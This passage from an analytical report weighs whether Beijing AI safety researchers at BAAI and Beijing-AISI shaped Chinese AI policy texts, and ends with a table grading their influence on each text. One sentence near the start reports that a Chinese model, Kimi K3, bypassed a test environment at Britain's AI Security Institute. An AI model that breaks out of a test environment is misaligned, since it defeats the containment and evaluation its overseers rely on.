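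The researchers may also have affected how Chinese officials understood the news. Officials already knew the language of loss of control and used it within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, which a regulator unfamiliar with the idea might have treated as ordinary hacking. They also could not treat the problem as purely American, because in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

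### Beijing's city government

Beijing's city government is the part of the Chinese government most likely to listen to these researchers, because it founded BAAI and supervises Beijing-AISI. It has acted on AI safety through its July 2024 plan, its funding for language model testing, and the group of laboratories, including Zeng's, that the Liu Chao Lab described.

These decisions show that the city supported the researchers, but not that it followed their advice. Beijing-AISI cannot have suggested the 2024 plan, because the city published it before the institute existed. Zeng could have advised officials personally, and he had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" only a month earlier, so he was at least promoting similar ideas when they wrote the plan. The group of laboratories gave his researchers a title and a place in the city's plans, but it did not require companies to follow their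 recommendations.

There is no public example of the city delaying a model, changing a rule or refusing money to a company because BAAI or Beijing-AISI advised it to. Such advice could well be private, since an institute that wants companies to share unreleased models with it would not announce what it found. In the public record, the city gives the institutes money and instructions and appears to get only research and prestige in return.

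### A verdict on each text

The grades below apply to BAAI and Zeng's circle, and would be higher for Tsinghua. "Moderate" means that a researcher probably sat on the committee that wrote the text and that some of its wording fits his known views. "Weak" means that the text contains ideas similar to a researcher's, but he is not known to have helped write it.

| Text | Best evidence of influence | Grade |
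|---|---|---|
| National principles, 2019 | Zeng's probable seat on the committee; a long-term clause close to his own | Moderate, and the highest of all |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | The same committee; a phrase on human control that Xi later used | Moderate, but more to Xue's credit |
| Party decision, 2024 | Dates only | None shown |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Overlap with two red lines from six months before | Weak |
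| Framework 2.0, 2025 | A stronger version of the same scenario; unnamed research institutes among the drafters | Weak |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | The same concerns, but Xi's speech and foreign incidents explain the changes better | Weak |

The grade for Framework 3.0 would rise to moderate if its acknowledgements named the institution and the institution had also worked on the passages about loss of control. The grade for the Party decision is the least certain because the Party reveals little about how it writes such texts.

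A national AI law would be a better test than any of these. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation. The researchers have made proposals that officials would be unlikely to arrive at by chance, such as Zhang Hongjiang's proposal that at least 10 per cent of AI research spending go to safety. If lawmakers adopted that figure, the similarity would be much harder to explain as shared vocabulary.
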